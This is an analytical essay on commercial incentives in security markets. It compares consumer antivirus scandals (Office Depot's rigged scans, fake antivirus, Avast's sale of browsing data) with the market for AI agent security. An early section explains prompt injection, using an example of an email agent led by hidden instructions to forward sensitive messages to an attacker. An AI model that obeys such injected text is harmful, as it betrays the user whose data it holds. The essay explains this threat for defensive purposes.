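# What the Consumer Antivirus Business Predicts About Commercial Incentives in AI Agent Security

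## Two security markets where buyers cannot check what they buy

Antivirus software finds, blocks and removes malicious programs on a computer or phone. Households have bought it for more than thirty years. Some vendors have used false alarms to sell it, resold their customers' data, installed unrequested software and tuned their products to do well in tests. Since about 2023, a second market has developed for securing AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to do things like read email, run code or make purchases. Vendors, some of them antivirus companies, promise to detect or limit attacks on these agents.

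Buyers of consumer antivirus and AI agent security are in a similar position. They pay for protection against an event that may never come, and they seldom find out whether the product would have stopped it. Economists have studied since the 1970s how sellers behave when buyers cannot judge quality, and the antivirus record shows how sellers behaved in one security market. Any claim that agent security will go the same way is a forecast, and the comparison has weak points.

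### The antivirus business

An antivirus program checks files against a list of known malware, watches running software for suspicious behaviour, and isolates or deletes what it judges dangerous. This requires deep access to the machine. Most products also send the vendor data, called telemetry, about the files, programs and web addresses they encounter, so that the vendor can spot a new threat on one computer and block it on the rest. This data also records what the customer does all day, and there is a market for it.

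Gen Digital, which owns the former rivals Norton, Avast, AVG and Avira, is an example of how antivirus companies make money. It sells through its own website and apps, partners, shops and computer makers, and it offers free versions to attract people who may later pay, according to a summary of its 2025 annual filing on edgar.tools. Most subscriptions run for a year, according to a company profile on Medici List. Net revenue was $5.0 billion in the year to April 2026, up from $3.9 billion the year before, though not all of it comes from antivirus, since Gen Digital (2026) also lists MoneyLion, a consumer finance business, among its brands.

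A subscription business depends on renewals. When customers decide whether to renew, they know the product's speed, pop-ups and price from a year of use, but they have learned almost nothing about how well it protects them.

### AI agents and what their protectors sell

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The characteristic attack on such a system is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the system reads, and the system follows them instead of its user's. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and other text through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them. In a direct injection, the attacker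 types the instructions into the system. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in a web page, document or tool output that the agent fetches. The Forum's example is an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

That theft requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send messages out, all at the same time. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one part defeats the attack but makes the agent less useful. An agent that can write only to approved addresses cannot forward the inbox to a thief, even if it tries to follow hidden instructions to do so. A buyer can check such a limit by trying a forbidden action and seeing whether it fails.

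Guardrails are harder to check. A guardrail is a filter, often an AI model, that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It misses some attacks and produces false positives, flagging harmless content as malicious. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is maturing.

The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 agent security products on 20 November 2026, in six groups.

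| Product group | Products | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 17 | Filter what goes into and comes out of an AI model |
| Tool gateways and skill scanners | 17 | Control which outside tools an agent can reach, and check tools and skills for flaws |
| Runtime monitoring | 23 | Find the agents at work in a company, watch them and enforce policy |
| Red-teaming | 16 | Attack models and agents on purpose, to find weaknesses before an attacker does |
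| Agent identity | 16 | Give each agent its own limited and traceable permissions |
| Audit | 13 | Record what agents did, step by step |

A skill is an add-on package of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability, much as an app does for a phone. Buyers of skill scanners cannot see the quality of either the skill or the scanner. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the common protocols for connecting agents to tools have a field for how to call a tool but none for how often its answers are right, so a reliable provider and an overconfident one publish the same advertisement.

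The directory marks 28 of the 102 products as acquired or parent-owned and 42 as open source. The count of 28 understates how much of the market large companies hold, because it leaves out products they built themselves. Six of the 17 guardrails are marked as acquired or parent-owned, including Lakera Guard (now Check Point's), Prompt Security (SentinelOne's) and the former CalypsoAI (F5's). Eight more come from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Cloudflare, Akamai and Fortinet. The other three come from two younger companies, NeuralTrust and Lasso Security, and an open-source project, Vigil, whose code last changed in January 2024. Guardrails have moved towards large owners in about three years, whereas antivirus took about three decades to reach the point where one company owned Norton, Avast, AVG and Avira.

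The directory's editors check each entry against the vendor's own website. All 17 guardrail entries are labeled "Lab: pending". A buyer can learn from the directory what each vendor says it sells, but not yet how well any guardrail works.

### Why a quiet year proves little

A customer learns little from a year without an incident, because the product may have stopped the attacks or there may have been none. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers reach one customer in twenty each year, and that a good product stops 90% of attacks while a bad one stops 20%. The chance of a year without an incident is then 99.5% with the good product and 96% with the bad one. A customer who was initially 50% sure of having bought the good product should be 51% sure after one such year and only 59% sure after ten. Real customers learn even less, because they often don't notice a successful theft, such as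 the copying of an inbox, which looks the same afterward.

Most buyers also cannot test for themselves whether a security product works. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) uses the example of a burglar alarm. The owner can set it and hear it beep, which shows that it is switched on, but testing whether it reduces burglaries would require a competent, representative and honest burglar. Even then, the next burglar will look for a gap that the first one missed. Similarly, a customer can check that a guardrail blocks a well-known attack, but attackers write new ones.

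Economists call a product of this sort a credence good, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The term extended an older classification of goods, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) with clothes, whose qualities a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, whose qualities the drinker discovers afterwards. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that customers still worry after paying the bill.

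The literature on credence goods distinguishes three ways sellers can cheat, and each has a security version. Sellers can undertreat by selling a product that misses the attacks it is supposed to stop, overtreat by "fixing" a machine that had nothing wrong with it, or overcharge by billing for a thorough service and delivering a cheaper one.

### Lemons

The concept of credence goods explains why buyers stay ignorant. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes how that ignorance affects the whole market, using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" and the buyer does not, so both kinds sell at one price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. Average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and more owners withdraw their cars.

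In Akerlof's formal model, the market collapses completely. Cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and every buyer values a car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay *p*, and no car sells at any price.

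The same thing can happen with security products. Suppose good protection costs 40 to supply and is worth 100 to the customer, while bad protection costs 10 and is worth 20. If half the products are good, the average product is worth 60, so buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay up to 60, and good vendors cover their costs and stay. If only a fifth are good, the average is worth 36, which is less than good vendors' costs, so they leave and only the products worth 20 remain. Good vendors leave whenever fewer than a quarter of products are good.

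A market above the tipping point is also at risk. At a price of 60, a good vendor earns 20 on each sale and a bad one earns 50. A good vendor could therefore earn 30 more per sale by cutting its research, and its customers would have no way to notice. If enough vendors did so, the share of good products would fall towards a quarter.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson 2001) applied this argument to computer security to explain why bad products drive out good ones even where vendors compete. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier 2007) names antivirus and firewalls as examples. In all these markets, Schneier wrote, the few products that succeeded were not the most secure, because buyers could not tell the difference. More than a hundred firewalls competed around 1990, and the survivors were easy to set up and did not annoy users. Schneier's example was the Secustick, a USB memory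 stick advertised as erasing itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at the website Tweakers.net found that it neither erased itself nor encrypted the data. These flaws were found because the product was simple and someone tested it. A firewall is much harder to test well, and by the time a tester has finished, the vendor has released a new version.

Grigg rejects Akerlof's lemons account, in which sellers know what they are selling. Security vendors, Grigg argues, often do not, because they face the same unpredictable attacker as their customers, and a buyer's ignorance does not prove that the seller knows more. In such a market, everyone follows whatever others accept as best practice. This describes much security buying fairly well, and it is a reason to be slower to assume that the vendor of a weak product is being deceitful. It weakens the economic argument less, because a vendor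 that spends more on research still cannot show customers the result, whether or not it knows the result itself, and so still struggles to charge for it. A vendor can also sell customers' data or frighten people into buying without knowing how well its product detects threats.

### An experiment with disclosure

An obvious remedy for hidden quality is to reveal some of it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 330 people in a simulated market for AI systems. Each participant made thirty judgements, on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each one, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Some participants saw only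 the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was useful but imperfect because a third of the lemons also had high scores. One group faced nine lemons and had full information about the systems.

People without information learned little, even though they were told after every decision whether it had been correct. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. The accuracy label did not change how often people used an AI system, but it changed which one they picked. With three or six lemons in ten, people who saw the label got roughly one more answer in ten right. With nine, the label made no significant difference, because three of the four systems with a high score were lemons. Participants with full information could identify the one good system with certainty, but they still delegated only 57.7% of decisions.

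So a partial but honest label helps when bad products are a minority or a modest majority, and stops helping when they dominate. Conditions in the experiment were in some respects better for buyers than in real security markets, because the labels were truthful and participants got feedback that antivirus customers never get. The experiment also had fixed prices and no human sellers, so it could not show good vendors leaving.

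### Six predictions

From hidden quality and the antivirus record together one can draw six predictions about agent security, each of which could turn out false.

1. Vendors sell by alarm. Customers cannot see protection but they can see a warning, and they are no better at checking the warning than at checking the product.
2. Users' data becomes a product. Security software has to look at what it protects. For antivirus that means files and browsing; for a guardrail it means prompts, documents and a log of what the agent did.
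3. Vendors bundle protection with things buyers did not ask for. A trusted program that already sits on the customer's system is a cheap way to deliver something else.
4. Headline detection scores overstate protection. A detection rate is the share of attacks in a given test that a product catches, and a fixed list of known attacks is much kinder to the product than an adaptive test, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the defence. Schneier saw an early form of this in reviews that ranked products by packets per second or number of signatures, which were easy to count and said little about security.
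5. Testers come to depend on those they test. Anderson traced how this happened in government certification. Under the Orange Book, an American standard, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Its European counterpart, and then the international Common Criteria, had the vendor pay the evaluator, which gave vendors a reason to shop around for the easiest ride. Anderson and Moore later wrote that some schemes were so badly run that "approved" products were less secure than random ones.
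6. Penalties arrive late and small. A customer who never learns of a failure does not complain, and one who does learn must show that the product was at fault. Theory suggests that this matters a great deal. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated credence-goods markets in which AI agents played buyers and sellers. In single encounters most of these markets broke down unless a liability rule forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Repeated dealings brought the buyers back, through lower prices, but the cheating continued. These were software agents following a stylised game, so the result is a hint about human markets and no more.

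### The objection from expert buyers

The main objection to the comparison is that the customers differ. Antivirus vendors sold to households, while agent security vendors sell mostly to companies that employ security staff. A company can run two guardrails side by side for a month, read the source code of the open-source ones, and write limits on data use into the contract. It can also pay red-teamers to attack the guardrails, which gives it information it would otherwise lack, or spend money on permission limits, whose effect its engineers can verify. A household can do very little of this, and a vendor who tried a fake virus scan on a bank's security team would probably lose the account.

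Expertise has not always helped, though. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name sellers, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired. Often someone else suffers when the product fails. A survey by the research firm Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, found that nearly every company rated its security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely between them. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) took this as a sign that security chiefs do not know how well their controls work. The survey is old and relies on companies' opinions of themselves, but nothing about prompt injection makes it easier to measure how well controls work.

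The objection is therefore strong against the predictions of false alarms, data resale and unwanted extras, because those practices worked on people who did not read the terms and had no one to ask. It is weak against the predictions of inflated scores and testers who depend on vendors, because Anderson's evidence on vendor-paid evaluation came from a market of governments and large firms. It does not apply where vendors sell agent protection directly to households, as Gen Digital has begun to do under the Norton name.

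## Office Depot's free PC scan and the sale of software through alarm

From at least 2009 until late 2016, people in the United States could have a slow computer checked for free at an Office Depot or OfficeMax store. The two office-supply chains, which merged in 2013, advertised a "free PC tune-up" that would include a virus scan. Employees ran PC Health Check, a program from Support.com, a California company whose technicians also did the repairs remotely under Office Depot's name. Office Depot and Support.com split the proceeds. In March 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, sued both companies and announced a settlement the same day. In its complaint, *Federal Trade Commission v. Office Depot* (2019), the agency called the program "a sales tool".

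Office Depot admitted no wrongdoing, and the FTC never had to prove its account at trial. The FTC's central allegation still has good support from a customer's scan report, employees, and reporters who took new computers into the stores.

### Four questions and a malware finding

An employee installed the program and ran it in front of the customer. The first screen asked whether the computer had any of four problems, and the employee entered the customer's answers by ticking boxes:

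- pop-ups or other trouble that prevented the customer from browsing the internet
- a computer that had recently become much slower, or was too slow to use
- frequent virus warnings, or demands to pay for virus removal
- frequent crashes

The program then ran a "Quick Malware Scan", which, according to the FTC, had no effect on the malware result. If the employee had ticked even one box, the program reported finding symptoms of malware, or in some cases infections, whether or not the computer had any.

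The FTC attached to its complaint one customer's printout from September 2015, the *Office Depot PC Support Agent Report* (2019). The printout rated the computer's overall health "POOR" because of one critical problem, "Malware Symptoms Found". On the next line, the result of the Quick Malware Scan was "Optimal", as were the results for antivirus, antispyware, firewall and Windows updates. The scan had found nothing, and few customers would have guessed that the "Malware Symptoms Found" line had a different origin.

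A "view recommendation" button then led to a description of the repair services. These typically cost $150 to $200, according to *An estimated 14,000 Washingtonians paid for repair services* (Washington State Attorney General's Office), and some cost more than $300, according to *How a major tech retailer allegedly exploited hacking fears* (HeraldNet).

The deception was presenting the customer's own complaint as the result of a scan. This also caught nearly every customer, since people seldom bring in a computer that is working well. The four questions themselves were reasonable, because malware does cause pop-ups, crashes and slowness, and an honest technician might ask about all of them. Some customers who answered yes must have had infected computers, but for them the finding was correct only by luck.

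### What the staff knew

Employees noticed the false results early. In 2012 an OfficeMax employee told corporate managers that the program reported malware symptoms on a computer that had nothing wrong with it, and wrote, "I cannot justify lying to a customer". In 2013 an Office Depot employee told the Florida attorney general's office that the software would make customers believe they had a virus. A year later another employee told management that independent scans found no problem on computers that the program had flagged.

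Management told stores to keep advertising the service and to turn at least half of all scans into sales. Employees who met their weekly targets earned extra commission, good reviews and promotions, and managers reprimanded those who kept missing them. One employee said staff had to run the program on every machine that came into the building, and that the company posted each worker's sales in the break room, according to Consumerist's *Office Depot Allegedly Diagnosing Computers With Nonexistent Viruses To Meet Sales Goals* (2016). Office Depot said it ran about 6,000 free scans a week, The Next Web (2016) reported. At that volume, meeting the target would have required at least 3,000 sales a week.

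The practice ended after Shane Barnett, an Office Depot employee in the Seattle area, went to the television station KIRO. Its reporters took six new Dell and HP computers to stores in Washington and Oregon and told staff the machines were running slowly, which according to the FTC was enough to produce a malware finding. Technicians reported malware symptoms on four of the six and quoted repairs of up to $200. IOActive, a Seattle security firm, then examined all six and found no malware. A sister station in Boston got similar results at OfficeMax stores. Tom's Guide's *Office Depot Faked Malware Infections on New PCs (Report)* adds that during these visits one technician seemed to record malware before the scan had shown anything, and another noticed that the laptop was new and told the customer to ignore the result.

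Office Depot said it did not condone the alleged conduct and suspended the program. The Washington attorney general's office credits KIRO's reports with alerting it and the FTC. The reporters could catch the false alarm because they knew beforehand what the scan should have found. An ordinary customer with a slow computer did not know this, and the employees who did had been complaining for four years.

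### The $35 million

Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com paid $10 million. The FTC also obtained orders that forbid both companies from misrepresenting the security or performance of a customer's device. Office Depot must also ensure that its software suppliers do not make such misrepresentations, and Support.com may not give others the means to make them.

Nearly all of the money went to customers. The FTC sent 541,247 cheques averaging $63.35, or about $34 million in total, about eight years after the first staff complaint. The average cheque covered less than half the cost of a typical repair. Washington State separately obtained $900,000 from Office Depot, which it held in case the federal refunds were not enough for its residents. The state estimated that 14,000 residents had bought the repairs between 2012 and 2016.

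### Fake antivirus

Some sellers of false alarms had no real product. In 2008 the FTC sued the people behind Innovative Marketing, which placed advertisements on popular websites through ordinary advertising networks. The advertisements showed a "system scan" that always found dangerous files, then urged viewers to buy software for $40 to $60 to remove them. The FTC said more than a million people paid. Most of the seven defendants settled or lost by default. The last, Kristy Ross, fought the case, and in 2012 a federal court imposed a judgment of more than $163 million and banned Ross from selling security software. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2014, according to the FTC.

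*The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman et al., 2011) examines how three fake antivirus businesses made money, using data from the servers that ran them. Victims typically saw a web page that imitated a virus scan, then installed a "trial" program that listed invented infections and kept interrupting them with warnings until they bought a licence for up to about $100. A little over 2% of installations led to a sale. That was enough for the three businesses to take in more than $130 million in total, because installations cost little and ran into the millions.

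Customers who realised they had been cheated could ask their card company to reverse the payment. A merchant with too many of these reversals, known as chargebacks, can lose its access to card payments. So when chargebacks rose, the operators gave more refunds, which kept the rate down and let them stay in business. Complaints did little to stop the fraud, because few customers complained and the operators could refund those who did.

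Office Depot aimed to sell to half of the people whose PCs it scanned, more than twenty times the rate that the fake antivirus businesses achieved. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one was a target and the other a result, and Office Depot's customers had already come in with a complaint. But a well-known shop with a person behind the counter had a large advantage over a pop-up from a stranger, since customers who had learned to distrust pop-ups had no similar reason to distrust the shop.

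### The suits over tune-up software

Support.com had faced a similar accusation before the FTC took an interest. In February 2012 a customer sued it over Advanced Registry Optimizer, a $29 program sold as a way to make PCs faster and more stable. A second customer joined over AOL Computer Checkup, a $4.99 monthly subscription. They alleged that a free scan exaggerated the number and severity of errors to sell the programs. The case, *Lagarde v. Support.com Inc* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ended in May 2013. Support.com agreed to add plain explanations of how the scans worked and what risk the reported errors posed, and it created an $8.6 million fund for about 759,000 buyers.

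Only 1,259 of them, or 0.17%, claimed their refund, although emails reached more than 92% of the group. Even after the judge had the payment raised from $10 to $25, claimants received $31,475 in total. The changes covered only those two programs, and PC Health Check stayed in Office Depot's stores for another three and a half years.

Two established antivirus companies faced suits of the same kind. In January 2012 James Gross sued Symantec, which then owned Norton, over the free scans in Norton Utilities and two programs from its PC Tools subsidiary. He had paid about $30 to fix what a scan reported. A forensic expert hired by his lawyers concluded that the software always rated a computer's health as low (SecurityWeek). The judge rejected the first version of the complaint as inadequate (Courthouse News, *Judge Halts Symantec 'Scareware' Class Action*). In March 2013 Symantec agreed to pay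 $11 million (Law360, *Gross v. Symantec Corporation*, 2012), and in May the court gave the deal preliminary approval. Symantec denied the claims throughout (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Gross v. Symantec Corporation*).

The suit against AVG concerned its PC TuneUp program. Christopher Rottner ran the free trial on his sluggish computer, and it reported numerous "severe" errors and then said it had fixed them. He then bought the program. A judge let the suit go ahead against AVG's European company but not its American one, according to MediaPost's *AVG Gets Mixed Ruling In 'Scareware' Lawsuit*. AVG also settled while denying the claims. The settlement, which a court preliminarily approved in December 2013 in *Theis v. AVG Technologies USA, Inc*, covered people who had bought the program over about two years.

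These suits are weaker evidence than the Office Depot case. No court found that Symantec or AVG had rigged anything, and a company may settle a doubtful claim because a trial would cost more. One law firm, Edelson, represented the plaintiffs in both cases. The plaintiff's expert made the claim that Symantec's scan always gave a bad result.

The suits also concerned tune-up tools, and none of them accused Norton's or AVG's antivirus scanner of inventing a virus. A plausible reason is that a virus scanner has to name any file it flags, and a rival's scanner can check the same file. Tune-up programs look for things like leftover files and outdated entries in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Almost any computer that has been in use for a year has some of these, and there is no outside standard for how many count as "severe", so a vendor can alarm users without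 reporting anything false.

### Michelangelo

Antivirus vendors have also raised alarms about viruses that did exist. In early 1992 newspapers and television warned of Michelangelo, which would overwrite data on the hard disks of infected PCs on 6 March, the artist's birthday. Several manufacturers had accidentally shipped it on new computers or software disks. John McAfee, founder of the antivirus company McAfee Associates, gave a widely repeated estimate that it might have infected as many as five million computers. Worried owners bought antivirus software in the weeks before the date. On the day, some 10,000 to 20,000 cases of lost data were reported.

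Most of the gap between the estimated five million infections and the 20,000 reported losses must have come from the estimate. Vendors could reply that people heeded the warning and removed the virus in time, and some certainly did. But warnings could explain the whole gap only if they had saved 99.6% of the infected computers, or 96% if nine losses in ten went unreported, and public warnings about computer security don't work that well.

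A customer who scanned for Michelangelo probably got an accurate result, because the scanners of the time looked for the virus's own code and most computers did not have it. The forecast that sent people to the shop was exaggerated. Such a forecast is harder to police than a rigged scan because it describes millions of other people's computers, which no buyer can check. The same is true of the threat figures that Gen Digital publishes today.

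### The economics of a free diagnosis

In all these cases except Michelangelo, one company examines the computer for free and sells the remedy, so it earns money only when the scan reports a problem. Suppose one in ten computers at a repair counter has malware, and every owner of an infected computer pays $150 to remove it. An honest scan then brings in an average of $15 per computer, while a scan that warns everyone and persuades half of them to pay brings in $75. The honest shop also has to pay staff to tell nine customers in ten that they need nothing.

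The customer is unlikely to find out afterwards, because a technician who "removes" malware that was never there returns a computer without malware, just as one who did a genuine repair would. Selling an unneeded repair like this is called overtreatment in the literature on credence goods.

A seller's free scan can still be useful. Reputable companies offer free scanners that find real malware, and many people would never learn of an infection without one. The Michelangelo virus destroyed data on thousands of computers, and some owners kept their data because a vendor had frightened them into checking. A rule against alarming customers would therefore block accurate warnings along with false ones. The important question is whether the warning depends on the state of the computer.

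### Could the scan have come back clean?

A simple way to test such a scan is to run it on a computer known to be free of malware and see whether it can return a clean result. KIRO's reporters did this, and so, in effect, did the technician who recognised the new laptop.

PC Health Check could return a clean result if the customer answered no to all four questions, so a tester who reported no problems would have seen nothing wrong with the program. The tester has to give the answers that real customers give and change only the state of the computer. PC Health Check failed this test because customers with slow computers got the same finding whether or not the computers were infected.

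A scan that warns every customer provides no information about whether a computer is infected. Suppose one in ten computers brought to a repair counter has malware, and an honest scan catches 90% of infected computers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A warning from this scan raises the chance that the computer has malware from 10% to 67%, while a warning from a scan that warns everyone leaves it at 10%.

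A vendor could pass the test and still sell mostly through false alarms. A scan that catches the same 90% but also flags 60% of clean computers will sometimes return a clean result, yet its warning raises the probability that a computer is infected only to 14%. To rule out such a scan, a tester needs to run it on many clean computers and count the false positives.

| Case | Result on a clean computer | Basis |
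|---|---|---|
| Innovative Marketing | Always a warning | Court judgment, upheld on appeal |
| PC Health Check | A warning if the customer reported any of four problems | Customer's printout, staff complaints and reporters' tests; settled |
| Symantec's tune-up programs | Always a poor rating, by the plaintiff's account | Plaintiff's expert; Symantec denied it and settled |
| AVG PC TuneUp | Unknown | One customer's experience; AVG denied the claims and settled |
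| Michelangelo scanners | Probably clean | How scanners of the time worked |

The test also applies to AI agents. Some vendors run automated attacks on a company's agent and then sell the company a guardrail, so they too profit from the faults they find. The company's engineers are better placed than Office Depot's customers were, because they can ask for the successful attack and rerun it. They can also give the vendor an agent with no tools or access to private data, which an attacker could do little with, and see whether the vendor still rates the risk as critical.

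## Avast, Urban VPN and the sale of protected users' data

Browsing data can earn a company money every day, including from people who never pay for the program that collects it, whereas a rigged scan earns money once, when the customer pays for the repair. Avast, a Czech antivirus company that now belongs to Gen Digital, passed its users' browsing histories to a subsidiary called Jumpshot from 2014 until January 2020. Jumpshot sold them to more than 100 businesses. Regulators in two countries investigated, and a Czech court has since upheld the finding that Avast broke the law.

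### What an antivirus program sees

An antivirus program needs access to files and running programs, and to block dangerous websites it also has to know which address the browser is about to open. According to the Czech Office for Personal Data Protection (UOOU), the data Avast collected included the web addresses a device had visited, the applications running on it, and information about the files stored there. Avast also gave each computer a Device ID derived from parts such as the processor and motherboard. The ID stayed the same even if the owner reinstalled the program.

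Vendors use such telemetry to spot new threats, but a program can protect users without an archive of everything each device has visited. It can compare an address with a blocklist on the user's computer and send nothing, or it can ask the vendor's server about the address without the server keeping a record.

A free product makes selling such an archive tempting. Avast counted more than 435 million users in 2019, and those on Avast Free Antivirus cost it money without paying any. Selling data that the program already collects adds little cost and doesn't change how the user's computer works, so the user sees no sign of the sale.

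Paying for Avast's software did not prevent Jumpshot from selling a customer's browsing data. Avast told buyers of its premium versions that the software would remove advertising, but according to the FTC's 2024 *Complaint*, it still passed their browsing data to Jumpshot.

### Jumpshot

Avast bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, in 2013 and relaunched it in early 2014 as an analytics company that offered clients insights from "more than 100 million online consumers worldwide". Clients could see where people went before and after visiting a competitor's website. The data came from Avast's browser extensions, its Windows and Android antivirus programs, and later its browser.

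The FTC put Jumpshot's gross revenue from the data at "tens of millions" of dollars. Even $99 million over more than five years would come to less than a dollar for each of 100 million people. Avast's main Czech company had a turnover of about €690 million in 2020 alone. Avast risked the reputation of a large software business for a small data business, which made commercial sense only while customers could not see what it was doing.

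In 2019 Avast asked users of some of its antivirus software to opt in to the collection and sale of their browsing data, and told them the data would not identify them. Fewer than half agreed. Until then, Avast had mostly relied on users not finding the setting that turned off sharing, or had given them no notice at all.

### "Anonymous and aggregate"

Where Avast described its data sharing, it promised that the data would be anonymous and aggregate, meaning that buyers would see totals for many people and never one person's record. The FTC collected its statements over the years:

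| When | Where | What Avast told users |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | Windows download page | The software would "stop anyone and everyone from getting to your computer" |
| May 2015 | Avast's web forum | Jumpshot's clients would get only aggregated results, from websites with at least 20 observed users |
| Until October 2018 | Privacy policy | Avast collected browsing data only to trace the source of an infection |
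| From October 2018 | Privacy policy | Avast anonymised browsing data and reused it for "third party trend analytics" |
| 2019 | Privacy policy | Jumpshot received only "an aggregated, de-identified data set of online trends" |

The forum post by Avast's chief technology officer described a reasonable safeguard. If a company publishes only the number of visits to each page, and leaves out pages with fewer than 20 visitors, a buyer learns very little about any one visitor. Jumpshot could have run a lawful and useful business that way, but it sold individual records.

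The chief technology officer also wrote that Avast informed users during installation. It did so only for the Windows program, and people who had already installed that program got no notice. The Android app had a setting to turn off sharing with third parties, but Avast left sharing on by default and did not mention the setting during installation.

### How the records led back to people

Before transferring the data, Avast ran it through an algorithm that was supposed to remove identifying details such as names and email addresses. Many of Jumpshot's feeds still included each page a person had visited, the precise time, the type of device and browser, and the city. Most feeds also included a number that stayed with the same browser over time, so a buyer could follow one person from site to site.

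The Czech regulator used an online shop as an example of how this could identify someone. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders a day, or about one every nine seconds. It buys a feed showing that a browser with a particular ID number opened its order confirmation page at 14:03:07 on a Tuesday, from Leeds. The shop's own records will usually contain one customer who fits. The shop can then link that customer's name to the ID number, and use the number to find everything else the customer did online, including purchases from other shops.

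Some web addresses are revealing even without being matched to other data. The FTC looked at a sample of 100 entries from the trillions that Avast and Jumpshot had kept. They included a link to a French dating site with a member's unique ID, Google Maps directions from one place to another, a paper on breast cancer symptoms, and a search for government jobs at Fort Meade, Maryland, paying more than $100,000.

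Avast argued that it had anonymised the data. Jumpshot's 2019 contract required it to replace Avast's user number with one of its own, destroy the original and never reveal how the two corresponded. This stopped a buyer from looking a person up in Avast's files, but it did not stop the shop in the example, which does not need Avast's number. The contract also said that the data "may include personal data" and required Avast to make only "commercially reasonable" efforts to remove direct identifiers. UOOU concluded that a complete browsing history can identify its owner whatever details the seller removes from it.

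### The buyers

Jumpshot's clients included advertising companies, consulting firms, investment companies, individual brands and data brokers. They could buy a feed of search terms and the results people chose, a feed of purchases with prices and sellers, or a feed of every click. Jumpshot normally limited the click feed to a particular website, so that an investor could study a company it might buy.

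Jumpshot's contract with Omnicom, an advertising group, had no such limit. From December 2017, Jumpshot agreed to supply every click on every website by half of its users in the United States, Britain, Mexico, Australia, Canada and Germany. The first work order set a fee of about $2 million a year. Omnicom could match Jumpshot's user numbers to those of Neustar, a data broker, and could sell its own customers products built from the data. Unlike aggregation, such matching is meant to link one person's browsing to whatever else a broker holds on that person.

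Some other contracts, including one with the data company LiveRamp, did not forbid re-identification. The contracts that did defined it narrowly, as linking browsing data to personal details such as a home address, and Jumpshot never audited whether its buyers complied.

### Exposure and closure

The Czech regulator was the first to come close to examining the sales. It inspected Avast's treatment of free and paying users from July 2018 to March 2019, while the sales were going on. Its inspector found that Avast could not properly show that it complied with the law, and in June 2019 told the company to fix the shortcomings. Avast began asking users for consent the next month. The regulator had not examined whether the transfers to Jumpshot were lawful, but Avast later argued, without success, that the inspection had settled the matter.

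Avast expected the business to continue when it signed a data agreement with Jumpshot on 30 August 2019 that was to run until the end of 2028. That December, Google banned Avast's extensions from the Chrome Web Store for breaking a rule on browsing data that had been in place since April 2016. On 23 December the FTC demanded documents. In January 2020 Motherboard and PCMag published the results of a joint investigation into the sales. In 404 Media's *FTC Fines Avast $16.5 Million For Selling Browsing Data Harvested by Antivirus*, Joseph Cox, who worked on the investigation, later described the FTC's penalty as a response to it. The FTC had demanded documents some weeks before the articles appeared, although the press was already scrutinizing Avast by then.

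Avast announced Jumpshot's closure on 30 January 2020. Jumpshot had never deleted anything and held more than eight petabytes of browsing data, or about 80 megabytes per person if spread over 100 million people.

### The orders, the fine and the refunds

The FTC announced a settlement in February 2024 and finalized it that June. Avast paid $16.5 million, less than Jumpshot took in. Avast may no longer sell or license browsing data from its own products for advertising, and it needs users' express consent to do so with data from other products. Under the order, which Clym reproduces, agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent. Avast also had 20 days to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any models and algorithms Jumpshot had built from that data, and to tell buyers to delete their copies.

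The order has two gaps. Avast had to swear that it had sent the deletion instruction, but it did not have to show that the buyers had obeyed. The ban also covers sales of data for advertising, so a sale to an investment firm that wants to estimate a retailer's revenue seems to fall outside it. Avast would still break the order if it misled users about such a sale.

Refunds went only to people who had bought the software, although Avast had also sold the data of people who used the free version. About 3.7 million customers could claim (ConsumerAffairs, *Claim forms going out to 3.7 million Avast customers*), but under 3% filed valid claims. In December 2025 the FTC sent those 103,152 people nearly $15.3 million, or about $148 each.

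The Czech fine was 351 million crowns, or about €14 million. The regulator started from 213 million, which was 30% of the legal maximum. It added 60% because Avast sold privacy protection while trading in its own customers' data, and another 30% because the breach was intentional. It took off 25% because Avast had moved to asking for consent. The decision covered only the two months of 2019 for which the regulator could prove the breach.

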